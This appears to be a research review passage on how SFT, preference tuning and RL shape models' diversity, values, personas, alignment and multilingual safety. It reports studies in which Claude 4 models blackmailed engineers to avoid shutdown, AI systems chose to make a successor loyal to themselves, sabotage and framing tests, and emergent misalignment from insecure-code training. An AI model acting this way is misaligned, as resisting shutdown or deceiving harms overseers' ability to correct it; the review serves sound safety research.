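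Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the answer format caused the sameness. They conclude that this restored no diversity on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks, but the final model's diversity on Reddit summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and its diversity on one set of news summaries more than doubled. The quality of those news summaries fell steeply, so their added diversity may have come largely from bad summaries.

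### Variety that comes from mistakes

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the base model got about half of its 16 answers right, while the Think model got about 15 right. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a more accurate model will give more similar answers even if it can solve the problem in just as many ways.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers, on six tasks with checkable results. On IFEval, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, and in mathematics 57% to 64% remained. For code, 38% remained on one benchmark and less than 10% on another, so most of the variety lost in code had been mistakes. The method doesn't work for stories or contested topics, which have no correct answer to select.

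The same caveat applies to RL-Zero's 93%. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred each fully trained model's stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety partly because it stayed similar to the base model, so its score isn't evidence that RL can produce an equally good assistant without narrowing its answers.

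Losing variety is a practical drawback even when the answers are good. If a model answers the same question 16 times and takes the most common result, the vote helps only if its mistakes differ. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, although Think also had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception in the question.

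### Why the two studies credit different stages

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their baseline already included SFT's effect. On Reddit summaries, the task they used, SFT removed 24% of the base model's diversity from Olmo 3 Instruct and DPO removed another 19%. Researchers who started from the SFT checkpoint would measure only the second loss and attribute all of it to preference tuning.

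Their SFT data also came from many Reddit users, so the SFT model learned from varied summaries, which left plenty of variety for PPO to remove. Olmo 3 Think was at the other extreme, with SFT data from only two teachers. Instruct lies between these cases, and on news summaries its DPO stage had much the same effect as RLHF in the earlier study.

The preference methods also differ. Kirk and colleagues used PPO with a learned reward model and a KL penalty, while Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on stored pairs, then with RL without a KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.6 in the Olmo study. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, which reduces variety, and the size of that reduction can differ between models.

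## Which stage sets a model's persona and values?

SFT strongly influences the opinions a model expresses. Ordinary preference tuning usually changes them less, mainly because the two answers in a preference pair rarely take different sides. When researchers build pairs that do take different sides, DPO can reverse a model's stance. Some of a model's character also comes from pretraining, since text about AI systems in the pretraining data can affect the model's choices even after SFT and DPO.

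A persona is the character a model presents to users, such as a cheerful helper or a dry expert. Persona consistency means keeping the same character across topics, over several turns, and when a user presses the model to change. Expressed values are the stances a model's answers take on contested questions, for example whether a country should accept more immigrants. Tone and formatting affect how a persona comes across, but two models with the same style can express different values.

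### Opinions after SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked expressed values from one checkpoint to the next. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates:

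value on topic T = average of (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose) over all answers about T

Drift magnitude is how much one of the three probabilities changes during a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps before that probability nears its highest or lowest point. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time, so the results probably depend little on the choice of judge.

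Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and the version of Alpaca they used has answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

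The base model and the loss were the same in both cases, so the data must account for the difference. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

In a sample of 500 WildChat examples classed as neutral, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The model may therefore have learned to avoid contested questions more than to weigh both sides. The responses came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so some of the neutrality that appeared during SFT may have come from GPT-3.5's preference tuning.

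### Preference pairs with and without a disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report "minimal to no value drift". This describes DPO on UltraFeedback well, since it changed no probability by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate. It describes SimPO and PPO less well, since they raised support for climate action by 0.27 and 0.20. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

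The preference data may explain why the changes were small. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in wording, tone or length. Training on these pairs rewards neither side of an argument, so the balance between the sides should stay as it was after SFT. Something similar could explain why Gemini's safety scores hardly changed after SFT.

To test this, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. The supporting answer was the chosen one in one set of runs, and the opposing answer was in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

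| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

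DPO can clearly change a model's expressed values when the two responses in each preference pair express different values. The main text of *Value Drifts* mistakenly reports a 0.46 rise in support for immigration in one run, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

The text also claims that DPO only partly shifts a model towards a stance that was rare after SFT. This fits the results for immigration but not for abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90. On six of the 11 topics, the Llama model moved further towards the preferred stance when that stance was opposition. Qwen3-4B did so on only two topics, which fits the claim better.

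DPO's closed-form solution offers a simpler explanation of partial shifts than the one Bhatia and colleagues give. The same reward adds fewer percentage points to a rare stance than to a fairly common one, as with sycophancy and formatting. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability, but DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, whatever the reference model's probabilities are.

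Their claim about β, the weight of the KL penalty, also appears to be backwards. They say that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model and a larger one allows more drift. The closed-form solution implies the opposite, which is the usual reading and the one they follow when discussing PPO. They report that varying β in DPO confirmed their claim. A short run could produce that result because the DPO gradient is also proportional to β, but it would not mean that a small β keeps the model close to the reference.

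The differences between the algorithms are less certain than the effect of the data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and SimPO's smaller changes to a target margin, beyond which the training signal fades. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of the gap.

Nor does PPO always preserve what SFT taught. In the results for the smaller Llama model after SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics when the opposing answers were preferred. On climate action, the increases were 0.42 and 0.11. (The appendix lists exactly the same drift magnitudes for Qwen3-4B after SFT on Alpaca, so at least one of the two sets is presumably a mistake.)

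### How developers train a character

Some developers now train a persona deliberately. Anthropic first added what it calls character training with Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. According to *Claude's Character* (Willison, 2024), Claude ranked its own answers to each message by how well they fitted the desired character, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. This preference tuning used no human comparisons, but Willison adds that researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

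Character training grew out of Constitutional AI, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes as relying on a written list of principles. Developers have published few details of the method, and Interconnects' *Character training* criticises this lack of transparency. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science". Anthropic's public accounts of Claude 3 don't show what the model would have been like without character training.

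Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete version that other researchers can repeat. They started from three small models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, in three steps:

1. They wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's list includes a willingness to tease people gently.
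2. They used DPO to teach the persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with the constitution in its prompt, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without it.
3. They had the DPO-trained model write 10,000 descriptions of itself, such as biographies, and hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. They then used SFT to train the model on these texts.

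This reverses the usual order of SFT and preference tuning. DPO introduces the persona, and SFT then reinforces it with text that already reflects what the model learned from DPO. The DPO step also includes a small SFT term on the chosen answers, so it isn't purely preference tuning. Because different models write the chosen and rejected answers, DPO could also teach the student habits of GLM 4.5 Air besides the persona, much as Olmo 3 became more sycophantic from training on pairs that rarely rewarded agreement.

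### Testing whether the persona lasts

A model's description of its own personality is weak evidence of how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and gave each trait an Elo score, a chess rating based on wins and losses, here against other traits.

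Training on a constitution made the chosen traits more common and suppressed opposite traits that the constitution didn't mention. It also made the three models' trait preferences more similar. Their average rank correlation rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

The researchers tested whether the personas held under pressure by adding instructions, such as one telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They then checked whether a classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas could still identify them. Personas created only by a prompt often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models held their personas best on average, and those trained with both DPO and SFT did better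 than those trained with DPO alone.

In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, without the persona. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a fine-tuned model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines how many examples of each persona it finds with how often it identifies a persona correctly. The last column shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent in a separate comparison on single prompts.

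| Model | F1 after DPO | F1 after DPO and SFT | Judged more coherent than DPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

DPO had already produced a recognisable persona in most answers, and the SFT step made it more stable. But Maiya and colleagues didn't train a version with SFT alone, or give the DPO version the same amount of extra training. The SFT data also included thousands of long conversations, which may have helped the model stay in character on a second turn regardless of the training objective. GLM 4.5 Air both scored coherence and wrote the chosen answers for DPO, so its scores may have been biased towards its own style.

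The follow-up test covers only two turns. The ten-turn conversations were training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persona would persist through a long conversation with a user who kept challenging it.

A persona can also affect scores that seem unrelated to character. The malicious persona lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 67.4% to 53.9%. The persona's constitution encouraged plausible but misleading advice, so the model may still have known many of the answers it got wrong.

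### Text about AI in pretraining

*Value Drifts* and *Open Character Training* both begin after pretraining, so neither can show how much of a persona was already there. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining data. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the harmful action for one model and the responsible action for the other.

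The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the scenarios based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
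|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Each article scenario had thousands of training documents about similar situations, so the model could have improved on those scenarios just by learning the answers to particular questions. Positive examples still helped on the textbook scenarios, so the model had learned more than that. Negative examples had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

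Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, and the model trained with positive examples did so in 9%. Because the post-training was identical, this difference of 25 percentage points came from pretraining.

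After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining also made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. But adding text about misaligned AI only near the end of base-model training had a lasting harmful effect.

Positive examples also worked when added late. When they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a short extra phase just before SFT, so "pretraining" is a rather broad label for the cause.

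The difference may have survived SFT and DPO because the safety data in those stages dealt mostly with toxic content and misuse by users, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and they didn't test RL or post-training aimed at these behaviours. They also trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation.

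### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a reason why pretraining should matter for character. To predict text by many people and fictional figures, a model must learn how they speak and behave. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this account, much of the Assistant's character comes from the personas in the pretraining text.

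Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. In a simplified version of the idea,

P(persona | prompt, answer) ∝ P(persona) · P(answer | prompt, persona)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns 95% probability to an honest Assistant persona and 5% to a malicious one. The honest persona would write insecure code unprompted 1% of the time, and the malicious one 40%. After one example of unprompted insecure code, the probability of the malicious persona rises to 68%. But if the user had asked for insecure code and both personas would have supplied it, the probability would stay at 5%.

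This matches the experimental finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can begin to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

Researchers found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely it behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful and professional human characters. During emotional conversations, models could drift along this axis and behave less like an assistant, which suggests that personas may be less consistent in long conversations than a two-turn test would show.

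Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains, and they think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities over existing personas. In one of their experiments, a user's message says that a coin toss will decide between an easy mathematics problem and a request for help poisoning a water supply, then breaks off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result that led to the mathematics problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference, so post-training had changed the text the model predicted outside the Assistant's turn.

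The account is also hard to refute. If a model makes a mistake no human would make, supporters of the account can attribute it to the model's limited ability to portray a human-like character. Nor does the account establish how much SFT and preference tuning each contribute, since either could supply the evidence that selects a persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version, accepts that developers also train some human-like behaviour directly, such as warmth.

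In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding descriptions of bad AI behaviour late made the assistant worse, but including them throughout pretraining made it better than training on ordinary text did. Marks and colleagues cite the paper as showing that more of these descriptions produce a worse assistant, but only the result for late additions supports this.

### Documents, demonstrations and RL for Claude

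Anthropic has since tested several training stages on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down. They concluded that most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and that the models fell back on expectations from pretraining in unfamiliar situations with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

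To change those expectations, the team trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then used SFT to train it on general conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The training on documents and stories used the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining, but took place afterwards. The result shows that such text can shape a persona, but not which of the original pretraining documents caused the problem.

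The choice of demonstrations also made a large difference. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. SFT on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples used the same training method and showed the same correct action, so the explanations seem to have mattered more than the demonstrations alone.

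A smaller dataset contained conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these lowered the rate further, to about 1%. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with SFT because it was quick, but they report similar effects when they used the same sets of prompts for RL with suitable rewards. For these behaviours, the content of the training seems to have mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

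The improvements from the constitution documents and the better SFT data lasted through later RL, and the models kept improving during it. But that RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the character would persist through long training on unrelated rewards.

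## Which stage carries behaviour into other languages?

A model that is helpful and safe in English may know too little Swahili, reply to Swahili prompts in English, give a different answer from its English one, or help with something it would refuse in English. Pretraining largely determines how well a model knows a language. SFT and preference tuning can both change the other three behaviours, and the size of the change depends on which languages the training data contain and who wrote the answers.

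### A few dozen examples in other languages

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tested how much SFT data a model needs in languages other than English. They used PaLM 2-S, which was pretrained on text in hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English instructions with answers, including LIMA's 1,000, and machine-translated them into 11 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Estonian and Swahili. They scored a model in each language by having a larger PaLM 2 model compare its answers with those of a model tuned entirely in that language. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

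Tuning in any single language helped in the others. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest average but still scored above 30% in nine of the other 11 languages. Replacing 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples spread over the other 11 languages substantially improved the results in those languages. In a second experiment, the training data covered only six languages, and the same small share also helped in six languages absent from the data. Scores in the absent languages approached 50% with three or four training languages, and adding more brought no clear benefit.

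*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared one multilingual model with separate models for each language, using Alpaca and machine translations of it. With the same amount of computation, the multilingual model did as well or better.

Forty examples can't teach a model 11 languages, so nearly all of the linguistic knowledge must have come from pretraining. Shaham and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of pretraining text in a language and how well tuning in that language transferred to others. But they chose their languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

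### Answering in the user's language

Shaham and colleagues' models replied in the language of the instruction, whichever language they had been tuned in. Many other models don't. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this failure language confusion. A confused model may write the whole response in the wrong language, switch for a few lines, or drop in single foreign words. They measured the first two with

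line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language / all responses

The test has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, where the user expects a reply in the same language, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. These are the pass rates of some of the post-trained models they tested:

| Model | Same language, average | Same language, Spanish | Same language, Korean | English prompt, reply in another language |
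|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 99.0% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, while Llama 3.1, a model of the same size, answered all of them in Korean. So a developer can fix the problem, but comparing two releases doesn't show which training stage fixed it.

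Marchisio and colleagues found that base models and models tuned mainly in English were more prone to language confusion. Adding a few examples to the prompt, multilingual SFT and preference tuning all reduced it, but none removed it completely. Since adding examples helped without further training, some of the confused models could already write in the right language but didn't do so by default. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) tested three Llama models with 8 billion parameters and focused on the one without multilingual instruction tuning, which often switched to English partway through a reply.

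RL can make language mixing worse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly from a base model, switched between languages in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first used SFT on long reasoning examples, then added a language-consistency reward to RL. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

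*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same initial SFT data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL continued. Adding the reward kept its language stable, left its mathematics scores about the same, and slightly lowered its coding scores. SFT on reasoning examples was therefore not enough to keep the language stable when RL did not reward consistency.

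After training a model with this reward, however, DeepSeek started the next round of SFT from the base model again, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes. The SFT data included about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the RL-trained model, so the new model could learn to keep to one language through distillation.

### Preference tuning with English preferences

Human comparisons are scarce in most languages, so it matters whether preference tuning works without them. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, covered 23 languages. It used DPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out, an RL method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt.

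In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested whether a reward model trained only on English preferences could select preference pairs in other languages. They used two multilingual models that had already been post-trained, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. They translated 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data into six European languages and had each model write 64 answers to every prompt in every language. The reward model then scored the answers. The chosen answer was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt.

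An English reward model might score every Danish answer too low, but for DPO it only has to rank them correctly against each other. It can plausibly do this because the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

The researchers compared DPO on these pairs with SFT on the original answers and their translations, and with SFT on only the model's own highest-scoring answer. The table shows how training on all seven languages together changed the average score on EuroEval, which tests reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar. The last row is the average of the rows above it.

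| Language | EuroLLM: SFT, translations | EuroLLM: SFT, own answers | EuroLLM: DPO | Aya: SFT, translations | Aya: SFT, own answers | Aya: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −8.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | −4.6 | −7.4 | +0.1 |
| German | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.2 | −6.9 | −7.6 | −0.1 |
| English | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −7.9 | −7.0 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | −4.8 | −2.1 | +0.9 | −3.8 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| French | −6.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −7.2 | −7.2 | −0.3 |
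| Italian | −9.9 | +5.0 | −1.3 | −11.3 | −10.5 | +0.6 |
| Dutch | −6.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −10.8 | −7.3 | +0.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −7.5 | −7.4 | +0.1 |

On these tests, SFT on the translated data clearly made both EuroLLM and Aya worse. DPO matched or beat the starting model in six of the seven languages for EuroLLM and four of the seven for Aya, but the gains were small.

For EuroLLM, changing the SFT data to the model's own best answers removed the average loss, so the data explain most of the gap between SFT and DPO. For Aya, the same change made almost no difference. The Aya result is surprising because training a model on its own answers should change it relatively little. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs, which could explain much of the forgetting in both models. The results therefore don't show that the SFT objective itself makes a model forget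 other languages. They also don't contradict Shaham and colleagues, who started from a base model with no earlier post-training to lose.

DPO looked better on open requests. With a Qwen3.6 judge, the DPO versions beat the starting models in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM and 55% to 66% for Aya. This judge's preferences may overlap with those of the reward model, which also comes from the Qwen family. With a second judge, Magistral, the DPO version of EuroLLM also won in every language, but by smaller margins, and the original Aya narrowly won in English and Danish. Zhang and colleagues trust Magistral less because it did worse on a test of judging answers in many languages.

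DPO also raised EuroLLM's average scores in some languages outside the training data, by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, whereas SFT on the translated data lowered them by 5.2 to 8.2 points. It is less clear whether translating the prompts was worthwhile. DPO in English alone raised EuroLLM's scores in the six other languages by about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 0.9 for separate training in each language. Without Italian, which had only three tests, English-only training did better, with a gain of 0.6 points compared with 0.3 for separate training.

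Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs answers generated by the model being trained. When EuroLLM was trained on Aya's answers instead, its average gain fell to about 0.2 points. But Aya is a much smaller model, so the quality of the answers changed along with their source. The study also covers only European languages written in the Latin script.

Preference tuning can do worse than SFT in languages a model knows less well. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SFT plus DPO with SFT alone on three base models, using preference pairs that GPT-5 had translated from English. For Llama 3 8B, the DPO version's length-adjusted win rate was 60% in Chinese, 59% in Indonesian and 65% in Korean, but only 46% in Swahili and 35% in Bengali. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

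Lee and colleagues then had the model rank four answers to each prompt, from best to worst: a good one in the user's language, a good one in English, a bad one in the user's language and a bad one in English. With this ranking, Llama 3's win rates rose to 62% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali, so poor coverage in pretraining can't fully explain DPO's failure in these languages. But Llama 2 still lost to its SFT version in both, so a better objective didn't always overcome poor coverage.

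Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, suggest that DPO handles some languages badly because of how tokenisers split text. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another. The difference between two answers may therefore be large in one language and small in another, even when the preference is equally strong. They propose adding this term to the difference, for a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b:

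α · log π(a | x) / log π(b | x)

Pokharel and colleagues' method uses the ratio of the chosen answer's log-probability to the rejected answer's. Because log-probabilities are negative, this ratio shrinks as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly, although they say it grows. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −20, the ratio is 0.5, and with the values swapped it is 2. They report that their method distinguished good answers from bad ones more accurately than DPO in every language except English. Since the ratio doesn't work as they describe, it is unclear why. They also trained on only 800 pairs, each with a machine translation and a corrected version of it.

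### The same answer in every language

A model can reply fluently in the user's language and still name a different capital of Australia in Korean than in English. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reduce such disagreements. They used MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages, and trained each model on 12 languages together. They measured consistency by comparing how a model ranks the possible answers in each pair of languages.

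In SFT, the models learned to give the correct answer. In DPO, they also saw a randomly chosen wrong one. Liu and colleagues' own method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), doesn't need to know which answer is correct. If x₁ and x₂ are the same question in two languages, and y₁ and y₂ the same answer, it trains the model towards

π*(y₁ | x₁) ∝ π₀(y₁ | x₁) · π₀(y₂ | x₂)^γ

and does the same in the other direction. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With γ = 1 in both directions, the unscaled values are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the right answer and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the wrong one, so the right answer gets a probability of 0.73 in both languages. The two languages now agree, but the model has become slightly worse in English.

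| Model | Consistency before | SFT | DPO | DPO, then DCO | DCO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +0.6 | +12.3 | +13.1 | +10.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B (base) | 73.6 | +0.6 | +6.5 | +10.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +3.1 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | +4.3 | +10.1 | +13.8 | +9.4 |

DPO followed by DCO gave the best results in four of the five models, although Liu and colleagues say it was best in all five. For Aya, DCO alone did better, and even SFT beat DPO.

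Part of the gain in consistency from DPO probably comes from higher accuracy, since answers in two languages will agree more often if the model gets more questions right in both. DPO raised Qwen2.5's accuracy outside English by 13.9 percentage points. But consistency and accuracy can change separately. SFT raised the same model's accuracy outside English by 6.7 points and hardly changed its consistency. Adding DCO after DPO raised Gemma's consistency by 3.7 points and slightly lowered its accuracy.

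Training on one subject also made a model more consistent on others. After DCO on 390 high-school microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B's consistency rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. Its non-English accuracy in college mathematics rose by 12.4 points. Economics questions can't have taught the model this mathematics, so the training must have helped it use its existing knowledge in other languages.

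DCO cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks in every language. It can also spread errors from a weak language to a strong one. When Liu and colleagues aligned English with Swahili using equal weights, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Swahili but fell by 4.8 in English. With γ = 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, English accuracy held steady and Swahili gained 4.2 points. Reversing these weights produced a more consistent but less accurate model, in which English lost 11.7 points and Swahili gained almost nothing.

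### Refusing in 12 European languages

Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English, but to about 34% in Slovenian and Latvian. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured these rates in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, then tested whether training in one language could close such gaps. They started with versions of two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed, and trained them using DPO on pairs in which a refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 1,400 test requests in each of 12 languages. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The widely used languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

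| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B: widely used languages | 8B: other languages | 70B: widely used languages | 70B: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

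Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests after English-only training. But the smaller model was safer overall after training in English than after training in all 12 languages. The English-only set also had one-twelfth as many pairs as the full set, so the larger model might have needed more examples rather than more languages.

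The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, and the results depended strongly on which language they used. After English training, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian requests, but after Latvian training, it gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the English requests. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian, English training led to fewer harmful answers than training in the language itself.

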